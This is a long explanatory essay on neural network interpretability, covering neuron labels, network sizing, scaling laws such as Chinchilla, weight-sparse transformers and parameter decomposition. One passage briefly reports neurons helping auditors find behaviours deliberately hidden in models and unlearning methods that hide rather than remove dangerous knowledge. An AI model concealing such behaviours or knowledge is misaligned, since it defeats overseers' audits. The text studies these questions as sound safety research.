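The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. A description as vague as "American places" would usually separate Colorado passages from random ones. The replacement test is harder and more relevant to understanding the network, since it measures whether the description can replace the neuron. Hidden units in the modular addition network passed a similar test with no loss of accuracy. In the language model, though, more than a quarter of the repairable damage remained, and such errors could build up if researchers replaced thousands of neurons at once.

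In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the anonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) checked whether the result about weak activity holds for other models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest had about twenty times as many neurons, so someone following its work on a single token would have more to read. The 7.8% figure for Goodfire's model also excludes the experts that weren't used for that token and one always-on expert that the researchers left untouched.

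Another post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), is about the choice of texts. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in untried situations. A neuron may have one clear job in ordinary text and another in a situation that the test texts don't include. The hospital's two XOR networks had the same problem with half tablets.

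### Reading what a neuron adds

Most labels describe what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead looks at what neurons contribute. In a transformer, a neuron multiplies its activity by a fixed list of outgoing weights and adds the result to a running total that later layers take as input. The researchers translated each list into the words it makes more likely.

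One neuron in a Llama model with 8 billion weights is active for questions about password cracking and the author of a Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks polysemantic. But in both cases it adds "John", first for the program John the Ripper and then for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. A test like the one from 2023 could therefore reject this neuron even though its effect is clear. This is another reason to distrust the 1.7% as a measure of how polysemantic the neurons are.

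In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a success at reading weights, because the result can be read directly from the outgoing weights. The claim is narrower than "one neuron, one job", since a neuron could still add different things on different occasions, for example when its activity changes sign. The work comes from a fellowship program at Anthropic, so it is a separate check on Goodfire's claims, though Anthropic has invested in Goodfire.

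### Naming neurons and explaining the network

Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and some of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He also argues that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect to form circuits, and that any account will be hard to prove complete. Hindustan Times illustrates this concern with a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

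The hospital's drug network illustrates Nanda's point about connections without any conspiracy. One of its two hidden units counts the tablets a patient takes, and the other counts the tablets beyond the first. Both descriptions are exact, but a doctor couldn't learn from them alone that the drugs cancel each other out. To see that, one has to work out what the output weights, 1 and −2, do for a patient on both drugs. This takes a minute with two hidden units. In Goodfire's test, 320 neurons in a layer were active for each token, so two neighbouring layers alone have 320 × 320 = 102,400 pairs of active neurons that might affect each other, and different neurons are active for the next token.

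Cammarata now thinks of neurons less as nouns and more as control flow, the part of a program that determines what runs next. He doesn't claim that naming a neuron is enough, and he wants to know what each one lets through and what it keeps out. He also expects the work to get easier, because every neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. On this view, mapping the whole network may be easier than searching it for one vague concept such as deception. He calls the most optimistic part of this argument highly speculative.

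Some early evidence suggests that named neurons help explain behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. In their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, single neurons chosen to detect harmful text did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were more useful for finding out how further training had changed a model. They helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

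## How network size is chosen, from hidden-unit rules to scaling laws

The third claim about opacity is that developers choose the number of neurons in a network from experience and cannot derive it. This also matters to people trying to interpret the network, because if each hidden unit stood for one rule in the problem, they could learn something from a unit's presence alone.

### What theory leaves open

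The best-known result on network size is the universal approximation theorem. As *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, a network with a single hidden layer can match any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like, if the layer is wide enough. The theorem doesn't give the required width or guarantee that gradient descent will find the right weights.

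Some later proofs do give a number. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) describes one for functions of a single input, in which a steeper function needs more hidden units, though fewer might do than the proof uses. Chong (2020), in *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks*, gives a formula for polynomials. With n inputs and a polynomial of degree d, this many hidden units are enough for any accuracy:

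(n + d)! / (n! × d!)

For the 46 variables in the pneumonia data, that is 1,128 hidden units for a polynomial of degree 2 and 18,424 for one of degree 3. But nobody knows which polynomial, if any, describes deaths from pneumonia.

Estimates of how quickly the error falls depend just as heavily on assumptions about the unknown function. In an online guide to neural networks, Warren Sarle cites two results. Under one set of smoothness assumptions, the error falls at least as fast as 1/√H, where H is the number of hidden units, so quadrupling the units is enough to halve it. Under weaker assumptions, the error may fall as slowly as H^(−R/I), where R is the number of bounded derivatives and I is the number of inputs. With two derivatives and 46 inputs, halving the error could take about eight million (2²³) times as many units.

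The number of hidden units needed also depends on the nonlinear function. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) proves that with a specially designed, discontinuous function, d + 1 hidden units can reach any accuracy on d inputs. For the pneumonia data, 47 units would be enough however complicated the pattern was. With so few units, the complexity can only go into the digits of the weights.

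Proofs that training will succeed require far more hidden units than developers use. *Quadratic number of nodes is sufficient to learn a dataset* (2019) guarantees that gradient descent fits every training example if the number of hidden units grows with the square of the number of examples. The 1997 pneumonia study had 14,199 patients, and the square of that number is about 200 million. Its network had eight hidden units, although it didn't have to fit every patient exactly.

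### Rules of thumb and held-out data

Practitioners have filled the gap with rules of thumb. *Developing an Optimal Model for Predicting the Severity of Wheat Stem Rust* (2024) lists several based on the number of inputs, Sarle quotes others, and Özesmi and colleagues recommend about ten training cases per weight. For the pneumonia data, with 46 inputs, one output and 14,199 patients, the rules give these answers:

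| Rule | Hidden units |
|---|---|
| Half the number of inputs | 23 |
| Two-thirds of the inputs and outputs combined | 31 |
| The number of inputs | 46 |
| Twice the number of inputs, plus one | 93 |
| At least 10 training cases per weight | at most 29 |
| At least 30 training cases per weight | at most 9 |

The first four answers would be the same even if the hospital had records for only 50 patients. Sarle calls such rules "nonsense" because they don't account for the amount of data, the noise in it or the complexity of the function.

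In one of his counterexamples, a network receives a position on a chessboard as two coordinates, x and y, and has to identify which of the 64 squares it falls in. The network needs no hidden units, because each output can compute p·x + q·y − (p² + q²)/2, where (p, q) is the centre of its square, and the highest score always belongs to the nearest centre. Another task has two inputs and only two classes, but the classes form interlocking spirals, and the network needs about 50 hidden units in one layer. The hospital's drug network also has two inputs and needs two hidden units.

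Developers of small networks therefore train several sizes and compare them on held-out data. Özesmi and colleagues start with no hidden layer, which gives a linear model. Next they connect each input to its own hidden unit, which allows curved responses but no interactions between inputs. Then they try ordinary hidden layers of increasing width. They train each design from at least five random starts, because the starting weights alone change the accuracy. Accuracy typically rises with the number of hidden units and then levels off, and they choose the smaller of two networks that perform about equally well.

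Sarle adds that the chosen network's score on the held-out data is too optimistic, since it was chosen partly because of luck on that data. An unbiased estimate requires a third set of data that wasn't used to choose the network.

The arrangement of the units can matter more than their number. In one of Sarle's tests, a network had to reproduce a surface with one hill and one valley. A network with a single layer of 50 hidden units and 201 weights had a test error of 0.008, while one with a layer of four units, then a layer of two, and only 25 weights had an error of 0.009. Adding a third unit to the second layer raised the error to 0.021, which Sarle attributes to training getting stuck in poor solutions.

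### Growing, pruning and searching

A developer can change a network's size during training instead of training each size separately. *Medical diagnosis using neural network* (2010) describes adding hidden units one at a time. The existing weights carry over, and only the new unit's weights start at random values.

Cascade-correlation, which Fahlman and Lebiere introduced in 1990, begins with the inputs connected directly to the output. It trains a new hidden unit so that its signal follows the remaining errors as closely as possible, freezes the unit's incoming weights and then retrains the output. Later units also receive the signals of earlier ones. On the hospital's drug data, the direct connections alone predict 0.5 for every patient. One hidden unit is enough to correct this:

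fall in pain = A + B − 2·ReLU(A + B − 1)

The network in the first example needed two hidden units for the same rule because its inputs had no direct connection to the output.

Pruning works in the other direction. *NeuroRule* (2017) starts with an oversized network, removes redundant units and connections, and then extracts if-then rules from what is left. The difficulty is to know which weights are redundant. Optimal Brain Damage, a method that LeCun, Denker and Solla published in 1990, estimates how much the loss would rise if a weight w became zero:

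rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × w²

The curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as that weight changes. A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.01 scores 0.02, while a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 10 scores 0.05, so the method would delete the larger weight first.

Scoring each weight separately can miss redundancy that two weights share. In the network ReLU(2a + b) − ReLU(2a), which Garson's algorithm misjudged, both connections from a score as important, although deleting them together would not change the output.

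Architecture search automates the comparison. A program proposes a design, trains it, scores it on held-out data and uses the scores to choose the next design, sometimes repeating this thousands of times. This saves the developer time, but it is still trial and error.

### When more weights help

People preferred small networks because they believed that a network with too few weights can't represent the pattern, while one with too many also fits the errors in the data. The best size should therefore lie in between. A small example with invented figures shows how this reasoning can fail. This time the effects of the two drugs add up, and each tablet gives half a point of relief.

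Suppose each tablet of drug A or drug B gives 0.5 points of relief. One patient takes one tablet of each and gets 1 point. Another takes one tablet of A and 1.1 of B, which should give 1.05 points, but a nurse records 1.2. The hospital fits linear models to these two records and uses them to predict the relief for a patient who takes one tablet of A alone, where the correct answer is 0.5.

| Inputs in the model | Fitted weights | Prediction for A alone | Error |
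|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| A, B | −1, 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| A, B, ward | 0.49, 0.51, 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

With two weights, only one solution fits both records, and it needs extreme values to reproduce the nurse's mistake. The third input is the patient's ward, 0 for the first patient and 1 for the second, and has nothing to do with pain. It gives the model infinitely many ways to fit the records. Gradient descent from zero ends at the one with the smallest squared weights, in which the ward absorbs the mistake. (The new patient is in ward 0. In ward 1, the error would be 0.14.)

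In 2019, Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak near the size at which it can first fit every training example, and then falls again. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNets and transformers later that year. The peak is highest when the data is noisy, and a well-chosen weight penalty can remove it.

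Evidence against the old belief that oversized networks predict worse had existed for two decades. Sarle cites experiments from the 1990s in which oversized networks predicted better. He sees no upper limit on hidden units, except computer time and memory, for developers who stop training early. The size of a network is therefore even less informative, since many sizes well above the minimum may do equally well.

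### Laws for models too expensive to compare

Developers choose the size of the largest language models by training many small models, fitting a formula to the results and extrapolating. Training the large model at several sizes and keeping the best would cost too much.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights. They found that the loss falls as a power of the number of weights, so doubling that number cuts the loss by about 5%. Among networks with a similar number of weights, shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This holds for predicting text, but *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) cites other work in which depth had an unusually strong effect on the tasks people use the models for.

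A developer usually knows the budget first. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so with N weights and D tokens the total compute is

C ≈ 6·N·D

A larger model therefore has to make do with less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best size grows as C^0.73. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found an exponent of about 0.5. Ten times the compute then calls for a model 10^0.73 = 5.4 times as large by the first estimate and 10^0.5 = 3.2 times by the second:

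| Increase in compute | Kaplan: weights | Kaplan: tokens | Hoffmann: weights | Hoffmann: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

### Chinchilla and Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, and estimated the best size in three ways. First, they trained each size for several lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Next, they fixed nine budgets and varied the size within each. The loss formed a valley, too high for small models that couldn't represent enough and for large ones that had seen too little text, and they located the bottom. Finally, they fitted a formula to the results:

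L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text.

The best size follows from the formula by calculus. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) goes through the steps. Replace D with C/(6N), differentiate with respect to N and set the result to zero, which gives

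α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

and therefore a best size that grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5 and the best number of tokens per weight is the same at every budget. With both at 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A, since 20^0.35 = 2.85.

The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. These results implied that Gopher, an earlier language model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens, was about four times too large for its compute budget. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute.

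Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every task. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also took less compute to run. These results tested a prediction made before the large run, for a training budget about 190 times the largest of the nine used to make it. But the test compared only one pair of models, which also differed in their optimizer and in the mix of their training text.

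The formula did not determine most of the architecture. Gopher and Chinchilla both have 80 layers, but Chinchilla's are half as wide, which cuts the number of weights to about a quarter. The researchers based such choices on earlier work and heuristics. They used fewer layers than one study recommended because this ran faster on their hardware.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which is the step size in training. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this by reproducing the older result and correcting one thing at a time, over more than 900 runs. On one of their two data sets, the exponent changed like this:

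| Setting | Exponent | Growth in size for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 6.8 times |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 5.1 times |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 4.0 times |
| Fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 | 3.7 times |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 3.1 times |

(Kaplan and colleagues' own raw exponent was 0.88, which they had adjusted to 0.73 to allow for the batch size.)

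Leaving out the last layer greatly understated the compute used by the smallest models, because that layer accounts for most of it. The warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models would ideally have finished training by then, so they needed extra text to get past it. Both errors made the best model size for small compute budgets look smaller than it was, so the best size seemed to grow faster with compute. The schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed made little difference.

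*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also traces the conflict to which weights each group counted. One group left out the weights that turn tokens into signals, and the other included them.

The disagreement mattered because Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. For ten times the compute, it recommended a model 1.7 times as large as Hoffmann's law did. Much of that difference came from how the researchers had trained their small models and counted their parameters.

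### A fit that stopped too early

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method had its own problem. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of about 240 runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

| | Published fit | New fit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
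| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Exponent a | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |
| Best tokens per weight | about 70 | about 20 |

The original fitting program averaged its errors over the runs instead of adding them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. Rounding in the printed constants added further error. The published range for a, 0.454 to 0.455, was also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check on the original figure and found an exponent of about 0.50, with a range more than forty times as wide as the published one.

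With the correction, the third method agrees with the other two, so the advice to increase weights and training text in equal proportion still holds. Chinchilla had already been trained on 20 tokens per weight.

The new constants also show why Gopher did worse than Chinchilla. By my calculation from the formula, Gopher's penalties are 0.05 for size and 0.13 for text, while Chinchilla's are 0.08 for each.

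Gopher had plenty of weights but too little text to train them on.

The individual constants remain uncertain. The standard error of B is more than half its value, though the exponent a is known to within a few hundredths. Different combinations of constants fit almost equally well, as with correlated inputs in a regression. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual precaution of running the fitting program from a grid of starting values (4,500 for this formula) and keeping the best result.

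### How developers size recent models

Twenty tokens per weight is a rough guide. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found it close to the best ratio on a different collection of text, and reports that the proportional increase in loss from using another ratio seems to depend little on model size. By the corrected formula, a model with twice Chinchilla's weights and half its text would have a loss only 0.004 higher than Chinchilla's.

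*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it costs less to run. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight.

A scaling rule measured on one design may not hold for another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same kind of formula to models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. The exponents were again about 0.50, but the best models used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Chinchilla's rule prescribes and were correspondingly smaller.

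Developers often choose the number of experts and attention heads by running small-scale ablations. Moonshot AI was unusually open about this in its 2025 report on Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion weights. In small runs, adding experts lowered the loss without adding compute per token, so the developers chose 384 experts, of which each token uses eight. Doubling the attention heads from 64 to 128 improved the loss by only 0.5–1.2% but would have raised the compute needed to process very long texts by 83%, so they kept 64.

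Settings such as the learning rate also have to carry over from small models to large ones. Suppose a hidden unit receives 1,000 signals of size 1, and a training step raises each incoming weight by 0.001, so the unit's sum rises by 1. With 2,000 signals, the same step raises the sum by 2, so a network twice as wide needs steps half as large. Greg Yang and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to develop a method, often called μTransfer, for tuning a narrow network and reusing the settings in a wide one. Porian and colleagues worked empirically. They found the best batch size and learning rate for models of 5 to 108 million weights, fitted power laws to the results, and used these to choose the settings for models of up to 901 million. Neither method determines how wide the network should be.

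### Prediction without derivation

Defenders of scaling laws can fairly object to the phrase "trial and error". Hoffmann and colleagues chose a model size before the expensive training run, and the result matched their prediction. Engineers also size bridges and aircraft from measured regularities, and people don't usually call that guesswork.

The objection is right about the method, but the regularities have limits. Kaplan's law was also a smooth trend over many orders of magnitude, but it gave the wrong network size. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves saw a slight curve in their data where the formula assumes a straight line, and warned that they might still be overestimating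 the best network size.

A theory that produced the exponents would be a stronger reply. Michaud and colleagues suppose that a model learns separate skills, starting with those that text requires most often. If the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), a model that has learned the first n skills has a remaining loss proportional to 1/n^α. If n grows in step with the number of weights, this is the second term of the Chinchilla formula. A skill must also occur often enough in the training text, which makes n grow as D^(1/(1+α)) and gives a data exponent of

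β = α/(1 + α)

The published Chinchilla constants come fairly close to the theory's prediction. For an α of 0.339, the theory predicts a β of 0.253, and the published value is 0.285. The corrected fit agrees much less well, with a predicted β of 0.258 and a measured value of 0.366 (standard error 0.02). The theory may still describe part of what happens, but it doesn't yield both exponents.

Sharma and Kaplan instead relate the exponent α to d, the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and arrive at α ≈ 4/d. An α of 0.348 would correspond to about 11 or 12 directions. Researchers could derive a model's size from this only if they knew d for English and the constants A and B before training anything.

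So the third claim holds, but in a weaker form than it's usually stated. Developers can't calculate a good total size from a description of the task, but for a familiar design they can predict one from measurements on smaller models.

### What the presence of a unit means

None of these methods is based on the number of rules in the problem. The 64 squares of a chessboard need no hidden units, and the single rule for the two drugs needs one or two, depending on the wiring. Sarle notes that a sine wave over a range of 100 takes 20 to 25 tanh units, although one unit that computed a sine would be enough. The modular addition network had 512 hidden units for one operation because its researchers chose that width.

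The compute budget largely determines how many weights a language model has. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a model trained with ten times the compute should have about three times as many weights, even though English grammar is the same. So if a neuron in the larger model has no counterpart in the smaller one, that doesn't show that the task required it.

Michaud and colleagues' theory suggests a partial exception, because in it the number of skills grows with the number of weights. But the theory relates only these totals and doesn't assign any skill to a particular unit. With superposition, several features could share the same units.

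A unit's presence is more informative in a network with no spare units. Removing either hidden unit from the hospital's original network breaks it, so that design needs both. But this doesn't show what each unit does, and the cascade version computes the same four answers with only one hidden unit. *NeuroRule* prunes the network before extracting rules because fewer units and connections leave less to explain.

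## Networks trained to have readable weights

Researchers can remove most of a network's connections during training, instead of pruning the finished network as *NeuroRule* does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models to predict Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, then tried to read the rest.

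### Forcing most weights to zero

After every training step, the program compares the sizes of the weights in each table, ignoring their signs, keeps the largest and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two of the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.05 and 0.3, it keeps 0.9 and −0.4. A weight set to zero can return if a later step makes it larger than one of the kept weights. The program gradually reduces the share of weights it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left.

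In an ordinary model of the width the researchers mostly used, each neuron receives 2,048 signals, too many for anyone to follow. Limiting each neuron to a few connections leaves a reader less to trace and makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

Sparse weights also help avoid interference weights, the accidental connections that superposition creates. In the pentagon network, which stored five features in two numbers, neighbouring features overlapped by 0.31, so a later unit that read feature 1 would also pick up 0.31 of feature 2. Someone studying the weights could mistake this connection for part of the network's method. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about this kind of training, sparse weights are a very straightforward way to be sure there are no interference weights.

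Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. Their circuits consist of nodes (neurons, or single numbers passing between layers) and edges (the nonzero weights that connect them). To remove a node, they froze it at its average value over ordinary code. A search program learned which nodes it could freeze while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

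The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted ordinary code equally well. In the reverse test, the researchers froze only the circuit and left the rest of the network alone. Performance on the task collapsed, so those nodes were necessary for it.

### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quote must close with a double quote, and the same goes for single quotes. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and nine edges:

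- In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
- At the end of the text, a later attention head looks back for a token that the quote detector has marked, so it ignores the words in between.
- The head copies the positive or negative signal from the opening quote to the current position.
- A positive signal raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative one raises the score of a closing single quote.

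A person can check each of the nine weights against this description, much as with the hospital's drug network. But the two neurons and the signals that the attention head uses have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the other 32 may matter for other code, so the description doesn't cover everything these parts do.

The circuit for closing lists provides stronger evidence, because it predicted the model's mistakes. A list inside another list has to end with two brackets instead of one. The model estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose a nested list has two open brackets in 10 tokens, for an average of 0.2, while a flat list of the same length has one, for an average of 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average drops to 0.05, and the model should close it with only one bracket, as if it were flat.

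The full model did make this mistake on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. When a comment before a flat list contained an unmatched bracket, the model made the opposite error and closed the list with two brackets. As with the XOR networks, many explanations can fit known behaviour, so successful predictions about new inputs are stronger evidence.

The researchers explained only three of the 20 tasks this way. They chose three that looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The training text may also have helped, since 10 billion of its 35 billion tokens were deliberately simple, repetitive code. The researchers didn't test how much difference this made.

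### What the zeros cost

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best model size grows with the square root of the training compute. A developer who trained a sparse model would therefore get roughly the ability of a dense model with 10 to 32 times fewer weights than the one the same compute could have trained.

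Sparse models of this kind are inefficient partly because of hardware. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks, compared with about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues think these sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

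For a model of a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights improved both the circuits and the predictions. But the researchers couldn't keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Gao and colleagues hope future sparse models will reach the level of GPT-3, a modest goal given that GPT-3 dates from 2020.

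Setting a smaller share of weights to zero may reduce accuracy less. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million weights to choose the next step in proofs written in Lean, a language for mathematics that computers can check. In the basic set of models, those with 75% zeros remained accurate, although training on a wider range of problems lowered accuracy at the same sparsity. A model with 75% zeros still has about 104 million nonzero weights to interpret.

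OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests getting around the extra compute that sparse models need by training them more efficiently or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues began work on extraction by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's signals into the other's. Training penalises bad translations, as well as bad predictions when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other.

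They then gave the dense model code with a double quote, changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model to "single", and translated the change back to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single quote. A similar change to a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest the dense model represents the type of quote in some form, but they don't show that it uses the same circuit as the sparse model, because the bridges translate signals and not weights.

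### Circuits that the model may not use

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But on one of the three tasks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model.

Drori then tested whether the search could find a circuit for something the model doesn't do. In the real task, the model completes a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "she". In the nonsense task, the right answer was "when" for a woman and "is" for a man. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder. But a search that can find a circuit for something the model doesn't do may also misrepresent how the model does a real task.

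Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". A circuit can output "him" because Leo is male, or because Mia is female and the other person must be male. Both rules work if the two people always differ in gender. The full model gave the right answer for 81% of sentences about two people of the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that got almost all of the same-gender sentences wrong.

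Drori blames the search rather than sparse training itself. The criticism also applies less directly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero instead of to their average. Using averages gave larger circuits (about 100 nodes for the pronoun task), which Drori thinks may have been more faithful. The list-closing circuit has stronger support because it predicted errors in the full model.

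### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights without searching for circuits. They set a single weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules, each a short program, for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted".

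To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the damage this way, while restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%. The rule could apply to at most half of the text, and it had to keep working on text that had played no part in writing it. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed reliably:

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
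|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia with 70 million weights (dense) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable rule. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter had one. Most weights still had no reliable rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

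### Splitting up an ordinary network's weights

Parameter decomposition works on networks that developers have trained in the usual way. It splits each table of weights into a sum of simple parts, each of which looks for one pattern in the incoming signals and adds one pattern to the outgoing ones. Suppose a layer computes

first output = 2a + b

second output = a + 2b

We can split these four weights into two parts. One adds 1.5·(a + b) to both outputs. The other adds 0.5·(a − b) to the first output and subtracts it from the second. When a and b are equal, the second part is zero and the first part alone produces both outputs, even though the layer still needs all four original weights.

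Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train the parts to meet four conditions:

- Together, they add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible matter for any given input.
- Deleting any combination of the parts that don't matter leaves the output much the same.
- Each part is as simple as possible, so the method penalises parts that matter for many inputs.

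The condition about combinations guards against the kind of error Drori found. In the network ReLU(2a + b) − ReLU(2a), deleting both of a's connections changes nothing, but deleting only one does. Someone who only tried deleting them together would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use an adversary, a program that searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly harmless deletions.

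Their model, with four layers and 67 million weights, appears to be the largest language model that researchers have split up in this way. They left out the tables that convert tokens into signals and back, which hold more than half of the weights. Splitting the rest produced about 10,000 parts in active use, of which about 205 matter for a typical token.

When the researchers kept only the parts that mattered, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model had reached a loss in that range after 8–12% of its training, so these parts miss much of what the model learned later.

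In one example, the number of parts the model needed depended heavily on how strict the test was. Given "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to the closing symbol ">". When the researchers deleted all the seemingly irrelevant parts at once, the remaining 14 were enough to predict ">". Under the adversary's deletions, those 14 failed completely, and the model needed 158. Removing two important parts from the full model cut the probability of ">" to 0.046 and raised that of other closing symbols, such as ")". These two parts therefore help the model choose the right kind of bracket, but they are a small fraction of the computation.

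The main failure is that a more persistent adversary still breaks the result. Searching for harmful deletions for 20 steps, the adversary moved the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of difference, but with 320 steps it moved them by 40. Some combinations of supposedly irrelevant parts therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can also exploit meaningless noise, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

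Their diagrams also show how strongly one part influences another, but not the formula that combines them. For the hospital's drugs, a diagram could show that both tablets affect pain relief but not that they cancel each other out.

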